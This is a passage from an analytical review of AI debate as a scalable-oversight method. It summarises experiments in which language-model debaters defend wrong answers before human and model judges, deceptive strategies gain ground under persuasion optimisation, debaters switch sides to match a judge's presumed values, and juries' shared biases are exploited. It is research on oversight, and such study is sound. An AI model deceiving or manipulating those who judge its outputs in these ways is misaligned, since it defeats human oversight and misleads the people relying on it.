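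The first is the quotation check. When the team removed quotations and let debaters only argue, GPT-4-Turbo became a less accurate judge because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Many real questions have no single trusted text to quote from. In the team's earlier trials, where the debaters had no more information than the judge, debate did worse than asking one model on nine of ten standard benchmarks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports hints, from discussions among similar judges, that wrong positions can be more persuasive than correct ones.

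Khan and colleagues used debaters that developers had already trained to be honest. These models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which revealed the right one to the judge. The team tried to prevent this by rewriting the instructions, but small changes had unexpected effects, and one change to the adviser's instructions led to concessions on a further 3% of the questions. Giving debaters advice on how to deceive when defending a wrong answer made them more likely to admit that it was wrong. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models that are willing to deceive.

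Third, best-of-16 sampling is a much weaker pressure than training because it can only choose among arguments the model already tends to write. Suppose a model produces a particularly effective deception once in every 1,000 attempts. A batch of 16 would contain it about 1.6% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning could make it the model's usual approach.

Repeated selection gives an idea of what more pressure might do. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, started with 35 short instructions for debaters, such as to use logical deduction, to flatter the opponent or to lie. The instructions belonged to seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters following them competed on QuALITY questions before a model judge. In each generation the researchers discarded the less successful half of each family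 and had a model write variations on the rest. (They did the reverse in one family, which they kept deliberately bad for comparison.)

After 20 generations, the instructions that won more debates also tended to produce higher judge accuracy, as Khan and colleagues had found. The correlation was 0.89, but that run used only ten questions, and the deliberately bad family of instructions may have inflated it. In another run, with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone.

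This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that deception wins in the end. It happened in one example run with a small model, which the researchers stopped two generations later. They don't report whether accuracy fell when the deceptive strategies took the lead. Still, 16 samples from a single set of instructions could not have revealed a change that took 18 generations to appear.

### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

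A debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, and might then defend it well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters' beliefs matter. They used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who is having a hard time. These questions have no agreed answers, so the study could not measure judge accuracy.

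Researchers asked four language models their views on 300 questions, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They counted a model's most common answer as its belief, and kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently. The models then debated each other for three rounds, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

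All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it usually rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes people more effort and may lead them to produce more elaborate arguments, but they are unsure whether the same applies to AI.

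The two results may not conflict, because one model judged whole debates and a different model judged single arguments, and the two could have disagreed about what makes an argument good. The judge's own beliefs could also explain the first result. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were arguing or what they said. If it shared most of the debaters' moral views, debaters who defended their own beliefs were usually also defending the judge's. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's beliefs played a large part, but they didn't measure those beliefs beforehand, so they couldn't separate the effect of agreeing with the judge from the effect of debaters defending what they believed.

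The same uncertainty affects the finding that honest debaters have an advantage. A model that has read a QuALITY story will usually believe the correct answer, so the honest debater benefits from the evidence and from any advantage of arguing sincerely. When a model is mistaken, any advantage of sincerity would help the wrong answer instead.

Carro and colleagues also found that speaking last gave debaters an advantage unrelated to truth or belief. In some of their debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round, and so always had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models, which suggests that speaking last misled the model judge. Khan and colleagues had avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time.

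Before some debates, the models could choose which side to defend. When the team described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's beliefs, the model often switched to the side the judge would prefer. It rarely switched when it knew nothing about the judge. The actual judge was told to be objective and never took on the described character, so the experiment doesn't show whether switching wins more verdicts. But in the original proposal for debate, debaters choose their own answers, and a debater rewarded for winning could learn to choose the answer the judge already favours.

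## Judges who lack the skill to follow the argument

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study couldn't see the story, but once a debater quoted the right passage, they understood it as well as the debater did. A judge who lacks a skill is in a worse position, because seeing the evidence may not help. In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to study this by showing people who couldn't program all of the code in question and asking them to judge debates about it. The team dropped the project after two small pilots, mainly because the language models were too bad at defending wrong answers.

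### Evidence that a judge can see but not read

For each question, the judge saw a short function (a piece of code that turns an input into an output), one input and two possible outputs. GPT-4 had generated the wrong output. The debaters and advisers were language models.

One function takes a number $x$ and a base. While $x$ is above zero, it writes the remainder of $x$ divided by the base to the left of the digits already written, then subtracts the base from $x$ (`x -= base`). The input was 8 with base 3, and the options for the output were 22 and 222.

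The code looks like the usual method for writing a number in another base, but `x -= base` subtracts the base from $x$ at each step, where the usual method divides $x$ by the base. For 8 in base 3, $x$ goes from 8 to 5 to 2 and then below zero. The remainder is 2 each time, so the function returns 222 instead of the correct answer, 22 (2 × 3 + 2 = 8).

A debater defending the answer 22 could truthfully explain how to write 8 in base 3, then add that `x -= base` moves on to the next digit. The honest debater could quote the same line and say that it subtracts 3. Both quotes would be accurate, but a judge who has never seen `-=` couldn't tell which debater was right about its meaning. Verified quotes help more in debates about a story, because they show what the text says and an ordinary reader can usually work out the rest.

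A judge who lacks the skill to follow the argument can rule against the honest debater even when that debater points directly at the decisive line. This differs from an obfuscated argument, where the honest debater can't find the flaw.

The judges had a search engine, which could have told them what `-=` means. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that without outside information, a dishonest debater could in principle invent a false but consistent account of how the programming language works. The team therefore hoped that a specific search would often decide the debate. In practice the judges searched about twice per session and searched badly, sometimes entering only the name of a variable, which means nothing outside that piece of code. A reader suggested that judges should ask both debaters what to search for.

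### Twenty debates and twenty consultancies

The five judges had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments, so they were used to judging debates. In each pilot, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, drawn from the same four questions. The first pilot used fairly easy code, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and adviser. The second used harder code and Claude 3 Opus.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
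|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the correct answer in debates | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability given to the correct answer in consultancies | 82% | 70% |
| Average turns in debates | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Average turns in consultancies | 7.4 | 8.1 |

The postmortem reports no accuracy for unaided judges, so debate can be compared only with consultancy and guessing. Debate did worse than consultancy by three verdicts out of 40. Even if the verdicts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, and they weren't independent because the judges shared eight questions.

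In their explanations, some judges who didn't understand the code described finding a part of the argument that they could check. In one consultancy, the adviser stated that 14 is less than 5, and the judge concluded that it was making up reasons. In another session, the question was about a function that looks for the word "croak" in the string "crocroakak". One debater attributed its answer to line 15 of the code, then to line 31, then to line 12. The judge noticed the contradiction, found two interleaved "croaks" in the string, and sided with the other debater.

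Vague explanations also helped judges spot advisers who were arguing for a wrong answer. One adviser had to argue that a function that counts sentences beginning with "I" returns 1 for "Hello world". When pressed for a reason, it described the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, and the judge decided that it had no evidence.

Another judge relied only on an adviser's consistency. The adviser claimed that a function returned 2 and answered every question by repeating that the list `dist` ends up as [0, 1, inf, 2]. The judge tentatively took this consistency as a sign of honesty. The answer was right, but an adviser defending a wrong answer could have repeated a false list just as consistently.

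### Liars who gave themselves away

The team wanted advisers who could exploit the judges' ignorance, and measured this by how often a lone dishonest adviser succeeded. The published averages imply that none did. In the first pilot, judges were right in every consultancy, although about half of the advisers were dishonest. In the second, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.6% with honest advisers, 87.5% with dishonest advisers and 70% overall. These averages are consistent only if eight advisers were honest and two were dishonest. The two judges with dishonest advisers must both have given the correct answer more than 50% to average 87.5%, so the one wrong verdict came from a judge who rejected an honest adviser's answer.

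So about seven advisers were dishonest, and none of them deceived their judge. The human advisers in Michael and colleagues' study deceived their judges 40% of the time. At that rate, the chance of all seven failing would be only about 3%.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague no matter how the team prompted it, and in one debate it argued for its opponent's answer in two consecutive turns. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it often changed sides. Harder questions reduced the refusals but also led the honest debaters to make more mistakes. For the second pilot, the team recorded how the code ran step by step and gave each dishonest model a copy of the record altered to support its answer, but this helped only slightly.

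The postmortem's author therefore doesn't regard the pilots as a negative result for debate. If judges can see through almost every lone adviser, the experiment doesn't reproduce the danger that debate is meant to address. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, however, describes the findings as mostly negative.

The pilots can't show how debate compares with consultancy when the liar is competent. But the liars' incompetence doesn't explain why judges got four of the 20 debates wrong. Both errors in the first pilot were about the base-3 function, whose code closely resembles a familiar procedure that gives a different answer. A poor debater may still win if the question already suggests the wrong answer and the judge can't follow the correction.

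### Model judges who can see the whole question

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied the same problem on a much larger scale, but with language models as judges. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and adviser, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, so the gap between debater and judge came partly from differences in ability.

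In three sets, the judge could not read the source text, as in the story debates. In five, nothing was hidden from the judge, and the questions covered subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. The last set combined text with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process.

| Type of question | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
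|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | Debate better | Debate better, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, where it made no difference |
| Text only, nothing hidden | Debate better | GPT-3.5: debate better (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0: no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5: debate worse |
| Text and images, nothing hidden | Debate better | Gemini Pro 1.5: no significant difference (p = 0.11) |

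Debate's advantage over an unaided judge was clearest when the judge lacked the text, but every judge did better by reading the text than by watching a debate about it. When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the most informative, because these models were weaker than the debaters but could still follow some of the argument. Debate helped them a little or not at all.

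The evidence that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts was also weaker. Kenton and colleagues found a modest effect when the text was hidden from the judge, but no clear trend on questions with no hidden text.

They then read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge didn't use the correction. In the story debates that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the most common problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotations. Better debaters can choose better quotations, but they can't easily help a judge who doesn't recognise a correct objection. The comparison is imperfect because this judge was the same model as the debaters, and so no less skilled.

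The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to consider only part of the question.

### Newer models and harder questions

These judges are now old and weak, and stronger ones do better. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports results for newer models on code, logic and mathematics. One model proposes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. The judge sees the whole problem and labels the solution right or wrong.

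Adding the critic raised accuracy on logic puzzles by about 11 points compared with a lone adviser for the two strongest pairs of models. On code, it added about 8 points for one pair and had no significant effect for two weaker pairs. The critic helped when it recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. The weaker judges tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check.

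Some of debate's apparent benefit also came from comparing it with a lone adviser. In mathematics, one weak judge scored 0.68 after hearing a lone adviser and 0.75 after a debate, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. But it also scored 0.75 when it saw the solution with no further argument, so debate looked better only because the adviser's arguments had made the judge less accurate.

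Even the stronger judges may have trusted the critic more than they checked it. In one of the pairs that benefited, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of labels it got right) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect "rubber stamping". A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this format is really an assisted grader, since neither model has to defend an answer it would not itself give. It therefore gives little evidence about judges facing a skilled liar.

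Debate did worse in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where small models judged arguments between stronger ones about expert-level exam questions. The study included only questions that exactly one of the two stronger models had answered correctly.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
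| Separate arguments from two advisers | 57.0% |
| Two advisers trying to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Most of the rise from 19.6% to 49.2% could come from narrowing the options. The exam questions had several possible answers, and the judge learned from the debate which two were in dispute. Choosing between those two at random would have given 50%. On the hardest exam, judges of debates scored below that, between 33% and 44%, so they may have been misled, although they could also choose an answer that neither debater had defended.

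In eight of the 12 combinations of models and exams, these judges did better when the experts argued separately than when they answered each other in a debate. The cooperative format did best on average, but it hardly relied on the judge, because the advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge nearly always accepted their answer. Jiang and colleagues assume honest advisers and acknowledge that dishonest ones could defeat either format.

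### People judging questions they can't answer

Fewer experiments have tested human judges on expert subjects. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people without specialist training answered questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read two arguments by a model, one for each answer, which is closer to double consultancy than to debate.

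People were right 55% of the time before getting any help. After the chat, those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69% of the time. The difference wasn't significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer.

When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments moved less towards its answer and were more often right, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison of accuracy in advance. The arguments may therefore have reduced blind trust without making people better at judging the subject. But the probabilities that these readers gave scored worse on a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

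The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the person reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to several questions, or both. Like the judges of the code debates, many of these people looked for inconsistencies, which they could detect without knowing the subject.

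That strategy works only when wrong answers come with contradictions. The code pilots give some reason to doubt that this will always hold, since honest debaters often contradicted themselves too, and a better dishonest debater would do so less. The postmortem proposes training models to mislead, so that researchers can test judges against skilled dishonest debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports more encouraging results from people judging unfamiliar science and technology topics, but people can often follow an argument about a topic that is new to them. The direct evidence on human judges who can't follow the argument comes from 20 debates in which the liars were unconvincing. These debates don't show that debate fails for such judges, but they also give no reason to expect the 84% or 88% accuracy of the story debates. The model experiments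 suggest that the benefit of debate depends on whether the judge can check the decisive objection once someone has raised it.

Irving and Askell suggested that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. These results fit that suggestion, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for experiments to find out whether people are above the threshold. A design used by Kenton and colleagues would suit such a test. They ran the same graduate-level science questions twice, once with nothing hidden and once with debaters quoting from an expert's explanation that the judge couldn't see. Repeating this comparison with human judges who don't know the science could show how much of debate's benefit comes from passing on an expert's words and how much remains when the judge has to assess the reasoning.

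## Judges who already hold a view

Judges in the story debates had no prior opinions about the plot. On many other questions that people might want to settle by debate, judges may already believe the wrong answer, and belief bias then helps the dishonest debater. Two research teams tested whether debate still helps such judges. Both found that it did, but some of the gains are smaller or less certain than they first appear.

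### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States according to their beliefs about COVID-19, including where the virus came from, how well the vaccines work and whether masks are effective. They divided them into a mainstream group and a sceptical group, and each person judged several factual claims. Some people heard from two AI advisers on opposite sides, and others from a single adviser. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played all of the advisers and was not told what the judge believed.

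On the COVID-19 claims, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points overall. The gain was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptical ones, though the gain among sceptical judges was not statistically significant. An earlier workshop version of the paper covered only COVID-19. The final version reports a range of 4 to 10% because it adds claims about climate change, where the gain was 3.8 points.

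These figures all compare people who saw a debate with other people who had a lone adviser. Rahman and colleagues write that debate helped sceptical judges "move toward accurate views (+4.7%)". The 4.7 points are the difference between sceptics in the two formats, though the wording could suggest a change in the same people's answers.

The lone advisers also differed between topics. On COVID-19, some argued for the correct answer and others for the wrong one. On climate change, the adviser argued for the side it preferred, as in the open consultancy mentioned earlier, and that side was right 92.5% of the time. A judge could do very well by agreeing with the adviser, which made it harder for debate to do better. Because wrong advice was rare, the 3.8 points show little about how well debate protects judges from dishonest advice.

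Mainstream judges seem to have gained more from debate because they did worse without it. Rahman and colleagues estimate that mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.70 times those of sceptical judges in consultancies and 1.10 times in debates.

| | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical judges | 64% | 69% |

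Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate particularly helps people with mainstream views by showing them competing evidence. Perhaps these people also trusted a lone adviser too readily, but that is a guess. The data don't clearly show a difference between the two groups. The gap between them was not significant in either format (p = 0.11 and p = 0.66), and neither was the difference between their gains (p = 0.13).

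The team also had two language models label the persuasion strategies in each session. In both sets of labels, debaters cited conflicting evidence in about two thirds of debates, and attempts to build rapport, tell stories or arouse empathy were rare. A judge therefore couldn't spot the dishonest side by looking for emotional appeals. Advisers defending wrong answers appealed to critical thinking somewhat more often than those defending correct answers (20% against 15% with sceptical judges, and 23% against 15% with mainstream judges). These counts don't show which strategies changed people's minds.

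A separate experiment used copies of GPT-4o as judges, each told to act as a person with particular demographics and COVID-19 beliefs. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters were given the judge's assigned character and 77.3% when they weren't. Tailoring arguments to the judge did not reduce the judges' accuracy here, but both debaters could do it, and neither had been trained to exploit that information.

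These imitation judges are poor substitutes for the people they imitated. After debates, they agreed with their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without an assigned character. Two judges who are right about 70% and 77% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The imitation judges may therefore have answered more accurately than people without sharing their errors, which are what matter for a study of misleading arguments.

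### Asking the same people before and after

Opinions about COVID-19 are often strong and political. Carro, Mester and colleagues chose less familiar subjects for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their ten topics included supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general belief, along with ten pairs of related specific statements. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507, mainly excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast.

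The main experiment went as follows.

1. Each person chose between two general beliefs, for instance that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not managed to build reliable ones.
2. The person then chose between two specific statements. In one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and in the other it only funded research and gave up. People also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
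3. The person read a three-round debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5. In the consultancy experiment, people questioned a single copy instead.
4. The person chose between the same two specific statements again.

This design compares each person's answers before and after the debate, so it shows both how many mistakes the debate corrected and how many people it led to abandon a correct answer. The team kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal in the debate experiments, which left room for both kinds of change.

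In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976 and that US rules kept it off profitable routes. The dishonest debater argued that research had shown such flights weren't viable, and that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This reasoning is sound if supersonic airliners never worked, so it would convince someone who already believes that but fail with anyone who remembers Concorde. Judges had no verified quotes and were not allowed to look anything up.

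Among the 92 people in this experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, after adjusting for multiple tests). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. If half of the advisers were honest, the formula for consultancy accuracy implies that people accepted honest and dishonest advice about equally often.

### How much the debate achieved

The people who read debates started out less accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing their second answers would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points, more than half of the reported gain. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, since the share of heads in 92 coin tosses would be at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

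Two later experiments on group discussion provide more evidence. In both, people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it, so they went through the same steps as the first 92 people. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
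| Debate only | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 18 | 14 |
| All debates | 324 | 157 (48.5%) | 190 (58.6%) | 58 | 25 |
| Lone adviser | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

The headline gain of 16 points is the largest of the three. Combined, they show a smaller gain of about 10 points but stronger evidence that debate helps. The final accuracy of 58.6% is clearly above guessing, and random switching, which would move accuracy towards 50%, doesn't fully explain the gain. Of the people who began with the wrong answer, 35% changed their minds, compared with 16% of those who began with the right one. Random switching would have made these rates about equal, as they were with a lone adviser (41% and 44%).

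It is less certain that debate beat consultancy. A significant change in one format and no significant change in the other doesn't show that the formats differ. In the main experiment, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The gap is larger for the change in accuracy, at 18.8 points (p ≈ 0.03, not adjusted for multiple tests), but more than half of it comes from the debate group's lower starting accuracy. With all 324 debate readers included, the gap is 9.9 points for final accuracy and 12.7 points for the change, both with p ≈ 0.1.

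The two formats differed in other ways besides the number of advisers. People read the debates as finished transcripts but chatted live with the lone adviser, and the pay was about £17 an hour for the debate experiment and £11.50 for consultancy. The comparison agrees with the study of COVID-19 claims, but on its own it doesn't establish that having an opponent caused the difference in results.

### Who still chose the wrong answer

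Reading a debate helped people with false general beliefs, but most of them still chose the wrong answer. In the main experiment, 9 of these 45 people chose the correct statement before the debate and 20 (44%) did afterwards. Among the 47 people with true general beliefs, the number rose from 29 to 33 (70%).

These results seem to conflict with those for COVID-19, where mainstream judges gained more than sceptical ones, because the studies measured gains differently. Rahman and colleagues compared final accuracy after debate with that after consultancy. By that measure, Carro and colleagues' figures give a gain of about 12 points for people with true beliefs and 10 points for people with false ones. People with false beliefs improved most from before to after largely because they had more mistakes to correct.

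The 26-point gap that remained between the two belief groups also contrasts with the COVID-19 debates, where mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, a false general belief led fairly directly to the false specific statement, since someone who thinks supersonic airliners never worked has little reason to believe that a country banned them. But a mask sceptic may have no particular reason to misjudge a claim about something else.

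The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, and some are debatable. For example, they counted as false the statement that nobody has yet 3D-printed a human organ, but whether it is false depends on what counts as an organ. A few of the people they classed as mistaken may therefore have held reasonable views.

The dishonest debaters were also at a disadvantage, because they were instructed to argue consistently from the false general belief so that they couldn't use ambiguous wording to agree with their opponents. In the supersonic debate, they had to deny that Concorde had shown anything. Without this restriction, a dishonest debater could have accepted that Concorde existed and argued only that the United States never banned it, which would have been harder for a lay judge to dismiss.

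In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions. But the margin of error for the difference is −15 to +13 points, so a substantial loss of accuracy is still possible. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so one may have been easier than the other.

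### Votes weighted by confidence

A jury can correct one member's mistake if the others don't share it. After the debate and discussion experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The members of each group had read the same debate and didn't know about the grouping.

In a confidence-weighted vote, each judge's vote counts in proportion to their confidence. Suppose one judge chooses the right answer with a confidence of 90, and two choose the wrong one with confidences of 40 and 35. An ordinary vote gives the wrong answer, two to one, but the weighted vote gives the right one because 90 is more than 40 + 35. If the confident judge had been wrong and the other two right, weighting would have overturned a correct majority, so the method works only if confident judges are right more often.

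People who were more confident in their verdicts were somewhat more likely to be correct. Among those who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75. Confidence was a weaker guide than in Khan and colleagues' story debates, where 94% of verdicts at the same threshold were correct, though people in the two studies used different scales.

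Weighted votes were correct in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% after it (p = .028). Ordinary majority votes were correct in 43.1% before and 62.5% after. Weighting thus added about two correct groups out of 72 both before and after the debate, and most of the improvement came from combining the answers.

Some of that improvement is arithmetic. If three judges each have a probability $p$ of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

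$$3p^2-2p^3.$$

Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members when individual accuracy $p$ is above one half, and less accurate when it is below. Suppose debate raises individual accuracy from 45% to 58%, the same 13-point gain that the 216 people made individually. Majority accuracy then rises from about 42.5% to 62%, or 19.4 points, which matches the gain that Carro and colleagues found for groups. Voting magnified the effect of the debate because the judges' accuracy rose from below 50% to above it. The larger gain doesn't mean that groups learned anything from the debate that their members hadn't.

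UK AISI lists it as an open question whether developers could improve alignment by giving more weight to feedback from more confident raters. These results give the idea some support, as long as debaters don't adapt to it. But the lone advisers raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving their accuracy.

### Discussion among people and among copies of a model

Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy in either of two experiments. In one, people discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, because six people changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. In the other experiment, each person talked to two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy went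 from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each given a true or a false general belief in its instructions. In panels of three, copies in a minority with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while copies in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than correct ones when both sides have the same abilities, which would challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

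This finding concerns discussions between identical models, and people showed no such pattern. The evidence is weak even for models. The difference between correct and wrong minorities in panels of three was not statistically significant, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that copies with a false belief may have stuck to their instructions more firmly. In panels that mixed several models with different assigned characters, the pattern reversed, and wrong minorities gave way more often than correct ones.

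People with false beliefs improved after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4, when assigned a false general belief, went from being right 13.1% of the time to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so their answers may reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

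The order of the arguments influenced some small models. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. A debater facing this judge would gain more from going first than from being right. Experimenters can remove this advantage by showing each debate in both orders, but the judge keeps any prior belief in both.

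### Errors that a whole jury shares

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A recursive protocol narrows a large question to a small claim for the judge to decide, as in the prime-counting game. The judge's average accuracy then matters less than their accuracy on the worst claim a debater can steer the debate to.

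Judges' random mistakes are less of a problem than their biases. In its safety case for debate, UK AISI expects random mistakes to cancel out over training, because a judge who makes them will reward a lie on one occasion and punish the same lie on another. A biased judge rewards the same kind of lie every time, so training can reinforce it. UK AISI suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong, but someone would have to know in advance which types those are.

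Adding jurors with the same bias makes the result worse. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right about a claim, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29% of the time.

A diverse panel of judges is harder to mislead if its members have different blind spots. Suppose there are three kinds of judge, each right only 20% of the time on a different weak subject and 90% of the time on other subjects. A debater who faces three judges of the same kind can steer the debate to their weak subject, where the majority is right about 10% of the time. If the panel has one judge of each kind, the debater can exploit only one judge's weak subject at a time. The other two are still right 90% of the time, and the majority is right about 85% of the time. This protection disappears if all three kinds share a weakness that the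 debater can find.

Carro and colleagues' results show that a shared belief can survive both a debate and a jury vote. In half of the 72 groups, most members held the false general belief. Majority votes in these groups were right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% afterwards, and weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure only to 44.4%. In the other groups, majority votes reached 83.3% accuracy. This supports the first part of the argument, because a dishonest debater would usually have won, without any special trick, before a jury whose members mostly shared the relevant mistake.

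The evidence that diversity solves the problem comes only from models. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of identical models. Members of the mixed panels had different underlying models and different assigned characters, so it is unclear which difference helped. The team did not test votes in mixed panels. It also did not compare diverse human juries with uniform ones, since the groups of three were people who had happened to read the same debate.

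The debaters in both human studies also couldn't carry out the attack that worries Voudouris and colleagues, because they didn't know their judges' beliefs and had to defend statements that the researchers had chosen. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern average performance, not the worst case. In a closer test, researchers would tell the debaters what each jury believes, let them choose which claim to present, and compare juries whose members share a belief with juries whose members don't.

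## Debates rewritten to exploit known biases

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University randomly assigned judges to debates with and without a particular misleading move, which none of the human experiments described so far did. They had a language model rewrite one side's case using a rhetorical trick and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The rewritten side gained about 8.6 percentage points on average.

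### Two suspects and six speeches

The debates were about four short detective stories. In "The Diamond Necklace", a guest named Fiona Duncan steals a necklace that a rich woman named Eleanor leaves on her bed during a dinner party. The main clue is that Duncan's pointed heels dent the carpet. Another guest, Colonel Barrow, arrives in a coat with large pockets, but Eleanor hangs it in the closet before the theft.

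The honest debater accused the culprit, while the dishonest debater accused the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most. The debaters took turns, first describing the facts, then making an accusation and finally rebutting the other side's case. They could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. Judges saw only the debate and couldn't question the debaters.

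Each story had one ordinary debate. The team also applied each of four tricks to either side, in two versions, which makes

$$4\times(1+4\times2\times2)=68\ \text{debates}.$$

Each judge, recruited online, read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the team excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast. That left 72 judges of ordinary debates and 297 judges of rewritten ones.

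### How the team wrote each trick

The instructions for the language model defined each trick and gave examples, some of which appear below.

| Trick | What the rewritten speeches did | Example |
|---|---|---|
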